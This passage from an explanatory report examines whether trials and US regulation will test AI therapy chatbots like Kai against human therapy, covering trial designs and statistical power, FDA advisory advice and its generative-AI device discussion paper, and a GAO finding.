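Of the studies planned for Kai, the closest to this trial is an experiment that its makers registered alongside the comparison with group therapy. It would assign students to Kai, weekly individual sessions with the university's counselling service, or a waiting list. The ISRCTN entry, last edited in April 2026, marks the whole study as completed but lists only one results article, on the group therapy experiment. The entry gives a total of 995 participants, the same number as in that article, so it doesn't show whether the second experiment took place.

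Even a published result would probably not settle much. Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), the study's protocol, gives a planned enrolment of 984 students for the first experiment but only 164 for the second, or about 55 per group. If nobody dropped out and Kai's users finished level with the counselled students, the confidence interval would still extend 0.37 standard deviations on either side of zero. That is too wide to establish equivalence within a margin of 0.3, and the protocol sets no margin. The protocol also schedules measurements only at the start and after three months. The second experiment could reveal a large difference between Kai and individual counselling, but it couldn't show that they were equal.

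Veeva's *Therapy and Tech Study*, another registered trial, describes a plan to recruit 204 people already in individual therapy and ask half of them to also use a chatbot such as ChatGPT. This could show whether a chatbot adds to therapy, but not whether it could replace therapy.

### What American regulators have asked for

In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Their advice matches much of the design above. They wanted stronger comparisons than a waiting list, few exclusions, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including how well patients function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses a danger. They also wanted testing to begin under a clinician's oversight.

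The committee was more demanding about a version that people could buy without a prescription. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), it wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials "over a substantial duration of time". It also said it might be important to show that a chatbot working alone performs as well as one with human involvement.

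That is a lower standard than matching a skilled therapist. A chatbot could meet it, and prove safe and better than a good control, without anyone having compared it with therapy. This is reasonable for a regulator, since a treatment needn't be the best available to be worth allowing. But it means the FDA's requirements may never produce the trial that would settle the comparison.

The FDA has not yet turned the advice into rules. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

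The law firm Covington concludes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA doesn't intend to create a separate standard of evidence for these devices. Manufacturers would have to test the finished product and not just the underlying model. The agency also asked how manufacturers should detect and respond to another company's updates to that model, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if devices were closely monitored afterwards. Accepting more uncertainty would make long trials of therapy chatbots before release less likely. Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years.

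The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in November 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* adds that some companies report finished or ongoing randomised trials, and that two have advertised a designation that allows faster review but doesn't guarantee approval.
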